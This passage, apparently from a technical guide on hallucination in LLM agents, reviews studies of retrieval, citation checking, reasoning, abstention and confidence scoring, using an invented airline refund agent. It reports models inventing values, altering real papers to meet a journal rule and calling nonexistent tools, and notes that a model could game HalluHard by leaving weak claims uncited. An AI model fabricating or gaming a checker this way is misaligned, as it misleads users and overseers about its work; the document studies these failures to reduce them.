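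Almost half of these errors occur when the right passage is in the context. Even with perfect retrieval, the agent would answer 10% of questions incorrectly, because it would also misuse some of the newly found evidence. If it instead abstained whenever it found nothing, it would answer 85% of questions and get 8.5% of all questions wrong, which is again 10% of those it answered.

More generally, let *r* be the share of questions for which the agent finds the evidence, *m* the share of those it gets wrong anyway, and *g* the error rate of its guesses. Then

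error rate = *r* × *m* + (1 − *r*) × *g*.

Each extra percentage point of *r* lowers the error rate by *g* − *m* points, which is half a point in the example. If *m* is larger than *g*, better retrieval raises the error rate. This can happen on questions the model usually answers correctly from memory, with an error rate of, say, 5%. If the agent searches every time and falls back on memory when it finds nothing, its error rate on these questions is 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.05, or about 9.3%.

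To estimate *m* and *g*, an evaluator has to check the trajectories and record, for each question, whether the necessary passage was in the context when the agent answered, because the two values can't be calculated from an overall error rate.

### Missing, misleading and conflicting evidence

A one-sentence instruction can prevent much of the guessing. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* (2026) describes a test of programs that extract facts from web pages. The testers made 42 pairs of pages, identical except that only one page in each pair contained the requested fact. Both pages contained a decoy, such as an old price where the current one should be. When the fact was missing, 16 models invented a value 70.7% of the time. After the testers told them to leave such fields empty rather than guess, they invented one 20.2% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from inventing values on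 14 of 36 pages to one, and Solar Pro 4 from 35 to 19.

The test was small, with one run per model, and the company behind it runs a marketplace for such services. The scores cover only the pages where the fact was missing, so they do not show whether the instruction made models leave out facts that were there. Still, a drop of 50 points across 16 models is unlikely to be due to chance.

When the same test was run on three commercial extraction services, with the instruction included, one of them, Firecrawl, returned an invented value on 24 of 36 pages. An agent that calls such a service receives the invented price as an observation, and what it writes about the price then agrees with the tool result. Comparing the two will not expose the error, just as it did not for the refund on the stranger's booking.

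The best models seem to do better when the document contains nothing resembling an answer. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026) asked models for a metric that did not appear in a long document. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% for not making one up, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%, and Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, scored 100%. The two tests used different models and documents, so the decoys may not account for the whole difference. For a support agent, near misses are probably the more realistic case, since customers ask about delays and the policy documents are full of clauses about cancellations.

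Partial evidence can support some conclusions but not others. Suppose the airline agent finds the rule that a delay of five hours or more earns a refund, but not the rule about travel credit. It can correctly tell the passenger that a four-hour delay does not qualify for a refund. If it adds that she is owed nothing, it is assuming that no other rule applies because it didn't find one.

An agent needs a rule for handling sources that conflict, which Liu, Gangal and colleagues call a conflict policy. An airline's help page might say that a three-hour delay earns a refund, while its policy document says five hours. The builder can rank sources by authority or date. Counting how many sources agree is a poor substitute, because five travel sites may all have copied the same outdated page. If no rule settles the conflict, the agent should report both versions or pass the case to a person. If the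 agent picks the help page without mentioning the conflict, its citation will be accurate, and a checker that opens only the cited source will approve the claim. To find this error, the checker must also look at the other search results.

Documents can also conflict with what the model learned in training. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, reports that models frequently add unsupported information or contradict their context even when the context is relevant. Their employer, Vectara, has tracked this on a public leaderboard since 2023. In the formula above, *m* is well above zero, and HalluHard gives an idea of its size.

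### How HalluHard checks a citation

Fan and colleagues released HalluHard in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. They took 200 of the legal questions from an earlier study of research tools for lawyers, and had a model write 50 more in the style of California bar exams. The research questions come from abstracts of papers published by 2023. Half of these papers have 5 to 30 citations and half have more than 1,000. The medical questions come from published guidelines, and the programming questions ask for help with Python, R, Scala or Elixir. Experts in each field reviewed the questions.

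Another language model plays the user. It reads each answer and asks a follow-up question, so that every conversation has three turns. Outside programming, each question carries an instruction to cite a source in the text for every factual claim. The judge, an automatic pipeline built around GPT-5-mini, then works through the answers:

1. It extracts individual claims that come with a citation.
2. It searches the web for the cited source, for up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough to decide.
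3. It downloads web pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the reference is correct and, separately, whether the source supports the claim. If it can't decide, it passes the claim to a model that searches the web on its own.

A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. If a source supports only part of a claim, the claim fails. In one case, the judge rejected a reference because the model gave an article's pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. The hallucination rate is therefore the share of claims that are unsupported as cited, and some of those claims are true. Statements of uncertainty count as abstentions, and the judge does not penalize a model when a source will not open.

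To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran 100 opening questions in each of the three fields where answers cite sources, and sampled five claims per answer, which gives at most 1,500 claims per model and field. Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the judge checks them for packages, installation commands and functions that do not exist. Any such error makes the whole response a hallucination. The test used all 200 programming conversations, which gave 600 responses per model.

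Two postgraduates checked the judge on more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took them about ten hours. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content decisions. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions. On content, SAFE reached 81.8% and an OpenAI model with web search 84.9%. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a human annotator agreed with the judge on 94% of references and 86% of content decisions. Most disputes over content were about strictness, such as whether a source must use the claim's own terminology, and the two postgraduates disagreed with each other for the same reason. Judge errors on this scale could easily produce a difference of a few points between two models, but not a difference of thirty. A later section explains how to correct for these errors.

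The design has one gap that matters for agents. The judge extracts only claims with citations, so it doesn't count false statements that lack them. A model could improve its score by leaving its weakest claims uncited.

### What changed when models could search

Fan and colleagues tested fifteen model configurations without web search, and their average hallucination rates ranged from 53.8% to 85.1%. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. Two configurations also ran with search. (The averages in the table give each field equal weight, so they mix claims with responses.)

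| Field, and what the rate is a share of | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases (claims) | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions (claims) | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines (claims) | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming (responses) | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

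Search greatly reduced the hallucination rate on research and medicine, but the rate rose for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases and for Opus 4.5 on programming. With about 1,500 claims in one comparison and 600 responses in the other, each rise is only about 1.2 or 1.3 times its standard error, even if all the claims are independent. Both rises could therefore be due to chance, but search brought no measurable benefit in either comparison. Most of the rise in programming came from Elixir, the least widely used of the four languages, where the rate went from 23.3% to 32.0%.

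These models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations, so the rates are a poor guide to the best current agents. But comparing each model's results with and without search still shows which errors search removes.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. With search, Opus 4.5's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and its content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The two rates without search add up to more than 100% because the judge also counts a claim with a bad reference as a content failure, on the grounds that a source nobody can identify supports nothing. The last two columns below subtract the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate, which leaves the claims that cite a real source that does not support them.

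| Research questions | Reference failures (share of claims) | Content failures as reported (share of claims) | Real source, unsupported claim (share of claims) | The same, as a share of claims with a correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% | 66% |
| With search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% | 74% |
| With search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% | 24% |

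Nearly all of GPT-5.2-thinking's improvement came from having fewer bad references. It cited real sources much more often but still misreported about half of them. A user who only checks whether the links work would miss these errors. Opus 4.5 improved both in citing real sources and in reporting what they say.

Fan and colleagues think the difference lies in what the two models cite. Claude Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedic pages much more often, while GPT more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources it could read. That choice is sensible for someone who wants a supported answer, but less useful for someone who needs the original research.

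The type of question affects hallucination rates even more than the choice of model. On three sets of questions about well-documented topics, OpenAI measured hallucination rates of about 1% or less for GPT-5-thinking with browsing and roughly 1% to 4% without it. On HalluHard, the same model without search had a rate of 64.8%. These results don't contradict each other, because HalluHard's questions are more obscure and a correct statement with the wrong citation also fails. A builder learns little from either figure about how an agent will handle refund rules without knowing how well documented those rules are.

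Companies have sold retrieval as the remedy for hallucination in legal research. *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), the source of most of HalluHard's legal questions, tested leading commercial tools that answer lawyers' questions from legal databases. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, a range that Voss (2026) still quotes for legal AI in *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate*. These rates aren't directly comparable with HalluHard's 33.0% and 35.6%, which are shares of single claims, because an answer with several claims has several chances to contain a hallucinated one. The similar numbers are therefore not evidence of a lack of progress.

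### Later turns and longer reasoning

In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose from one turn of the conversation to the next. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the context. They counted how many of the wrong references from the first turn of the research conversations reappeared later. GPT-5.2 repeated the largest share, 34 of 166, while Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. Models do repeat earlier mistakes, but for most models repeated references are too rare to explain the whole rise. The follow-up questions may also have become harder. That would fit the results in programming, where rates fell over the conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this fall to requests that narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

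More reasoning before an answer had mixed effects. Without search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46.4% of legal claims with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Both models cited more sources as effort increased, with GPT-5.2 going from 647 different references to 920. More detailed answers contain more claims that could be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one.

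In the test with short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained more often when it reasoned, especially on obscure facts, while DeepSeek's models did the opposite. GPT-5.2's tendency would help an agent that must decide when to look something up, but a builder can't assume that a given model has it.

### Whether more searching would be enough

Sometimes the agents should have searched more. GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate on programming halved with search, and an agent that has looked for a refund rule in one place can usually look in another.

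Extra rounds of searching have diminishing returns, however. If each one finds the evidence for half of the questions that still lack it, the invented agent's error rate falls from 17.5% to 13.8%, then 11.9%, then 10.9%, and never goes below 10%, while every round takes as much work as the last. Retrieving more documents also fills the context with more that look relevant but don't answer the question. If two extra rounds raised the misuse of evidence from 10% to 14%, the error rate would be 15.7%, which is worse than the 13.8% after one extra round without that side effect.

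Some of the money would be better spent on checking the agent's answers. The agent could run a verifier like HalluHard's judge on each draft before sending it. Fan and colleagues paid about 11 cents for the web searches used to judge ten answers, and more for the model that read the results. HalluHard's judge sometimes disagreed with human annotators, so a verifier like it would miss some bad claims and block some good ones. It also wouldn't catch bad claims that lack citations unless the builder required a citation for every claim.

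Search also can't help with a source that the agent is unable to read. HalluHard's judge could parse PDFs but the models could not, so they often described papers whose full text they couldn't read. The remedy is a better reading tool, or a rule that the agent may only make claims about text it has opened. Fan and colleagues expect more computation and better reading to fix such failures in citing sources for detailed claims. They are less hopeful about obscure facts, because new ones appear all the time. That seems too pessimistic for an agent with a live search tool, if someone has published the fact and the agent searches for it.

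A harder limit of retrieval is that some facts aren't stated in any source. For example, no document lists the $240 credit that this passenger should get. The agent has to take the length of the delay from the flight record, find the rule that covers it, and apply the rule to her fare. It could retrieve both documents and still get the answer wrong. There is some evidence from medicine on how common such errors are. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), physicians audited the hallucinations that remained in models' answers and traced 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge, so more documents would not have fixed most of those errors.

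Inference also makes citations harder to check. In one of HalluHard's legal conversations, a model cited a ruling about the trademark "Fish-Fri" for a general rule on when puns count as descriptive. The judge accepted the claim because the ruling does treat that misspelling as descriptive. The human annotator rejected it because the court stated no general rule about puns. A reader might find the generalization reasonable, but the citation attributes it to the court. The airline agent can avoid this by citing the flight record for the four hours and the policy for the credit rule, and by presenting the step from one to the other as its own inference. A checker can then compare each premise with its source and judge the inference separately.

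## Structuring the reasoning before an answer or action

The airline agent has to work out the passenger's $240 credit itself. A builder can prompt it to write out its reasoning before it answers or calls a tool. Developers also train "reasoning models" to do this at length, mostly with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's sampled outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Five procedures

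In step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before the result. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists three refinements. Self-Ask splits a question into sub-questions, Least-to-Most prompting solves simpler sub-problems before harder ones, and Plan-and-Solve makes a plan before carrying it out. *ReAct* alternates written thoughts with tool calls. A fixed output format makes the agent fill in named fields that a program can read.

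| Procedure | What the agent writes in the refund case (invented) | Errors this can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | "Due at 2:00, now leaving at 6:00, so four hours late" | Wrong arithmetic, or a conclusion that contradicts an earlier line |
| Sub-questions | "How late is the flight? Which rule covers that delay? What did she pay?" | A question left unanswered |
| Planning before acting | "Read the flight record, read the delay rule, check eligibility, then pay" | A missing step, such as paying without checking eligibility |
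| Reasoning between tool calls | "The refund tool returned an error, so no money has moved" | A plan or belief that a tool result contradicts |
| Fixed output format | Booking number, length of delay, policy clause, amount | An empty or malformed field, or an amount that does not match the clause |

All five methods help the agent compare things it has already written or read. Gu and colleagues point out that such methods largely assume the problem has a solution, and don't check whether the necessary information is available.

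### Valid steps from a false premise

Suppose the agent has misread the delay clause and reasons as follows:

1. Any delay of more than two hours earns a refund.
2. This flight is four hours late.
3. Four is more than two, so the passenger is due a refund.
4. She paid $240, so the refund is $240.

Every later line follows from the first and the arithmetic is right, so checking the reasoning alone reveals no error. The agent then confidently promises money that the airline does not owe. To find the error, someone has to compare the first line with the policy.

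Better reasoning can't make a chain of inference sound more often than its premise is right. Suppose the premise is right 70% of the time, each of three later steps is right 90% of the time, and errors are independent. The whole chain is then sound 0.7 × 0.9³ ≈ 51% of the time. Perfect inference would raise this to 70%, and only better evidence could raise it further.

However, reasoning can help a model recall a fact it learned in training. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original text leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer ordinary questions about it. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to reason, thinking first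 recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known. It recovered only about 5–15% of the facts that were not stored, and some of those may have been good guesses. The passenger's booking number was never stored, so more thinking will not produce it.

A model may also recall false facts while reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, used a model with web search to check every fact in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning on a corrected version of SimpleQA. Reasoning chains with only correct facts led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a gap remained when they compared chains for the same question. Keeping only the chains whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. That improvement depends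 on search results from outside the reasoning.

### Fields that must be filled

A program can reject a refund request whose booking field is empty. But if the field accepts any six characters, a made-up code such as K7TQ2M passes. Requiring a value catches omissions, but it also gives the agent a reason to invent one. A safer form also accepts "not provided", which stops the refund and makes the agent ask the passenger for the code.

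In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) tested what models do when a form requires an answer in every field. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were asked to name ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer-science topics, without any tools. This was hard because the best-known papers in these areas mostly appeared at conferences. The models had to give the journal, volume, issue and page numbers for each article, and the prompt said that "All fields must be filled in". Each model did the task with reasoning and with little or none. Twenty students then looked up the listed papers on Google Scholar.

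| Share of 250 records | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, openly not from a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these (by subtraction) | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |
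| Accurate in every detail, journal or not | 56.0% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 49.2% |

(Niimi also gives 8.8% for GPT-5.2's invented papers without reasoning, but the count of 20 in 250 makes 8.0%.)

With reasoning, both models broke the journal rule far less often but altered real papers about twice as often. One record listed the Autoformer paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference, as an article in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, with a made-up issue and page range. These alterations are harder to notice than open violations of the rule. A user can see that a conference paper is not a journal article, but someone who searches for an altered reference will find a real paper with the right title.

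Niimi's description of this as a trade of honest violations for distortions is incomplete. GPT-5.2's violations fell by 61.6 percentage points, while its altered and invented papers together rose by 8.8. Most of the difference seems to be real journal articles, which the prompt asked for, and more of GPT-5.2's records were accurate in every detail. Gemini also followed the rule more often, but fewer of its records were fully accurate. The rise in invented papers was statistically significant only for Gemini.

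No prompt in the experiment allowed blanks or fewer than ten papers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of requiring a complete list. Niimi recommends letting models say when they cannot meet a constraint. The web-page test in the previous section supports this, since models invented far fewer values when they could leave fields empty.

### Calling tools that do not exist

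*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training a model to reason makes it invent tool calls. The test has 296 requests in each of two settings. In one, the model has no tools. In the other, it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response is to say that the necessary tool is missing. A response counts as a hallucination if the model makes up a tool or misuses the irrelevant one.

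They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on tool-use tasks. Two training runs used the same data, rewards and settings, but only one required the model to write its reasoning before acting.

| Version of the model | Hallucinated responses, no tools | Hallucinated responses, irrelevant tool | Score on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
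| Trained to think, then act | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Requiring the model to reason made a very large difference, but the model that reasoned also learned the task much better. Any method that taught tool use equally well might have made the model just as quick to call tools. But hallucinations also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model to reason about school mathematics without any tools, which counts against that explanation.

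Other reasoning models do much better on the same test. Qwen3-8B can answer with its reasoning mode on or off. When given no tools, it hallucinated on 5.4% of requests with reasoning on and 4.1% with it off. When given an irrelevant tool, it hallucinated on 56.8% with reasoning on and 36.2% with it off. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the rate was about four points higher with reasoning on in both settings. With 296 requests per setting, only the 20-point difference is clearly larger than chance. The prompt in the irrelevant-tool setting told reasoning models to think and then call functions, which may have encouraged unnecessary calls.

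When the trained model had no tools, telling it not to use tools it didn't have only reduced hallucinations from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and fabricated responses brought the rate down to 55.8%, but it also lowered the score on tool-use tasks from 0.45 to 0.34, still well above the 0.22 before any training. A program can reject calls to tools that don't exist, but it can't stop the agent from making up a tool's result in its message to the passenger.

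### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Training a model to reason before it answers can make it less likely to abstain when it should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, because they leave out information, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. For example, a dog owner writes that a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. The study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention on such questions was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training works best. Letting one of the models reason at greater length improved its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. OpenAI's o1 showed no consistent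 pattern. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

Gu and colleagues found that two reasoning models often gave definite answers to questions with missing information, even when their reasoning included a mention of the gap. Such mentions appeared in 45% and 53% of cases, but the models abstained in only 19% and 21%.

One remedy requires the model, before it tries to solve the problem, to write a short section that reviews the information given and ends with "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop and abstain. Models were trained to follow this format, and the result was compared with a prompt that asked for a similar check.

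| Model and method | Noted the gap | Abstained | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| With the prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| With the trained format | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| With the prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| With the trained format | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

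After training, the models almost always abstained once they had noted a gap. Accuracy on complete questions fell by four or five points, partly because the models refused to answer some of them. For Qwen, the prompt alone produced most of the improvement. A builder could try the same idea on the airline agent by having it state, before any refund call, which message or tool result contains the booking number.

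### Why the findings conflict

There is also good evidence that reasoning reduces errors. Recall was better with reasoning in Calderon's and Gekhman's results, and GPT-5.2 made fewer unsupported legal claims in HalluHard when it reasoned. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that reasoning models seem to hallucinate more, but that researchers still dispute whether this holds after a complete course of training.

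Training recipes explain part of the disagreement. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on two sets of factual questions. All four models trained on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning became more accurate, while most of those trained with reinforcement learning alone became less accurate. However, accuracy does not show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, and the recipes differed in many ways.

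Rewards are a more specific suspect. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found more hallucination on three benchmarks after reasoning training. It traced most of the errors in a sample of 200 to wrong reasoning steps, and suggested that rewards based only on the final answer were to blame. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, changed the reward directly. They had found that reasoning models usually mention the missing information within the first quarter of the chain and then keep going. Their reward for a response is

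0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*,

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and counts a proper abstention as correct, *n* is the number of sentences in the chain, and *k* is the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 10 and then abstains. It earns 0.63 if the chain runs to 40 sentences and 0.92 if it stops after 12.

Training four small models this way raised their abstention rate on unanswerable questions by about 17 points and shortened their reasoning by 44%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A simpler reward that scored only the final response also improved abstention. So a reward based on the final answer need not discourage abstention if training includes unanswerable questions and rewards the model for declining them. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) likewise rewarded "I don't know" when none of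 a model's sampled chains reached the right answer. Its measure of hallucination fell by 58–72%, and the models still attempted 86–91% of questions. These results fit Kalai and colleagues' account that models guess because scoring favors guessing.

Longer answers can make a model look worse even when its individual claims are more reliable. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 5 claims per answer without reasoning and gets 4% of them wrong. With reasoning, it makes 12 claims per answer and gets 3% wrong. If the errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one false claim rises from 18% to 31%.

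Whether reasoning reduces hallucination also depends on the mix of tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that reasoning models do better on complex tasks but can hallucinate more on simple ones that need no reasoning. Suppose reasoning cuts wrong answers to answerable questions from 30% to 15% but raises wrong answers to unanswerable ones from 40% to 60%. The overall error rate then falls from 32% to 24% if a fifth of the questions are unanswerable, but rises from 35% to 37.5% if half are.

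These explanations are plausible, but few studies separate them. In their October 2026 review, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues searched 58 sources for a controlled comparison in which one specified change improved reasoning and made a model less factually reliable. They found none. A trade-off may still exist, since many of the studies weren't designed to detect one. Yin and colleagues' pair of training runs comes close to such a comparison, but it concerns tool calls in one small model rather than factual accuracy.

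### What a written chain shows

Yu and colleagues describe two wrong answers that need different repairs. In the first, a model had to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. It gave the remainder for 1024 as 29 instead of 1, made three similar mistakes, and so answered 27 instead of 3. Comparing the answer with the reasoning would not have revealed these mistakes, because the two agreed. In the second, the model correctly worked out that either of two pairs of clues was enough to solve a puzzle, but it wrongly decided that a third pair was also enough and then chose an option that contradicted its correct results. Comparing the answer with the reasoning would have exposed that contradiction.

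The airline agent can fail in either way. It may reason from a false two-hour rule and promise a refund, or it may correctly work out that the customer is due credit and then write "refund" in the message. Many companies show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. Someone who sees only the message can still check it against the policy, but can't tell where the error began.

Even a complete chain may not show how the model reached its answer, because the chain is itself text the model generates. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on the SimpleQA questions was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with the repeated phrase and 27.9% with real reasoning. The repeated phrase therefore produced about three-quarters of the gain, despite having no relevant content. A single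 "Let me think." helped less, which suggests that the model used the extra text for computation that the words did not express.

The content of the reasoning can matter as well. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts from the original chains, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered much of the benefit. But a reader can't tell from the chain alone which parts influenced the answer, including when a model answers a question it should have abstained from. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models carry internal information about whether a problem is solvable, even when they answer an unsolvable one.

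An evaluator can test whether a reasoning step affects what the agent does by changing the step and letting the agent continue. Suppose the evaluator replaces the two-hour rule in the airline agent's reasoning with the correct five-hour rule, and the agent still promises a refund. Then the written rule probably did not produce the promise, and correcting it would not have protected the airline.

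## Scoring confidence and deciding when to abstain

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether its answer is correct, so many developers also compute a confidence score. The system answers or acts if the score is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. The threshold formula given earlier is useful only if the score is a good estimate of the probability of being right.

### Where a confidence score comes from

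The confidence score that takes the least computation comes from the model's token probabilities. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the model gives each token a probability as it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks with length. If every token had a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer would score 0.73 and a ten-token answer 0.35. Many methods therefore use the geometric mean, which is 0.9 for both. Neither score separates uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about the wording. When asked for France's capital, a model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" even if it gives almost none to any other city.

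A builder can also prompt the model to state its confidence, which works even when the provider hides the token probabilities. But models tend to state high, round numbers, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), and training on human preferences may strengthen this tendency. A variant called P(True) gives the model its own answer and measures the probability the model assigns to the word "True".

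Agreement among repeated samples is a third source. The best-known measure is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges.
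3. Calculate SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*), where *p*(*c*) is the probability of meaning *c* and the sum runs over all the meanings.

The probability of a meaning can be estimated from the token probabilities of the answers in its group or from the group's share of the samples. The two methods worked about equally well.

Suppose the airline agent answers the refund question ten times. Five answers say the passenger is due credit, three say a refund, and two say nothing is due. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten different meanings would score 2.30. If all ten answers promise a refund, there is one meaning with probability 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is zero whether or not the answer is correct.

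If the agent learned last year's refund rule in training, every sample may repeat it, so the score can miss this stable false belief. Farquhar and colleagues designed the score for errors that are arbitrary as well as wrong. For example, a model may sometimes name the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar one. They call these errors confabulations, though Kim and colleagues use the word differently. They write that the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

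A fourth source is a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers the model computes between input and output. Builders train the probe on questions with known answers, so it can learn to recognize some errors on which all the samples agree. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found that many of a small Qwen model's answers had zero entropy. Some of these were wrong, and the team's probe often rated those as riskier than the right ones. But a probe needs access to the model's internal computations and a set of labeled answers. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a probe performed worse on questions unlike its training data.

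The last source is a separate verifier, which may be a model that opens the cited document or a program that runs the agent's code against tests. A verifier can use evidence the agent never had, so one that reads the current policy could catch the outdated refund rule. Using a verifier takes more work than using the other scores, and verifiers also make mistakes, as HalluHard's judge does.

### Calibration and ranking

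A confidence score can be well calibrated and still useless for deciding which answers to withhold. If an agent is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every answer, its calibration is perfect, but the score does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, an agent that assigns 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one separates them perfectly, but anyone who took the 95% literally would be badly misled.

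Researchers usually use AUROC to measure how well a confidence score ranks answers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, against 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe. But which confidence score ranks answers best depends on the model. On trivia questions, Phillips and colleagues found that semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe for a Llama model (0.884 against 0.813) but a lower one for Qwen (0.844 against 0.888).

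The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. A builder with labeled data can correct the scores, for instance by replacing "90%" with "70%" if such answers are right 70% of the time. The standard corrections never reverse the order of two scores, so they repair calibration but can't improve the ranking of answers by confidence.

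### What a filter lets through

What a filter can achieve depends on how well the confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. A filter flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, and the agent abstains on the flagged questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
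| Withheld | 80 | 140 | 220 |
| Released | 720 | 60 | 780 |

The error rate among released answers falls from 20% to 60/780, or 7.7%. Coverage falls to 78%, and 80 people who would have had a right answer get none. If the agent had made only 50 errors before filtering, the same filter would withhold 95 right answers to stop 35 wrong ones. A filter may therefore stop being worth using as the agent becomes more accurate.

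Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and error rate, and plotting all the pairs gives the risk-coverage curve. With a good score, the error rate keeps falling as the agent answers less, but with semantic entropy it can stop falling. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 answers have zero entropy, the lowest possible value, and 48 of those are false. Even the strictest threshold must release all 600 or none, and releasing them gives an error rate of 8%, so a builder who needs 5% can't reach it with this score.

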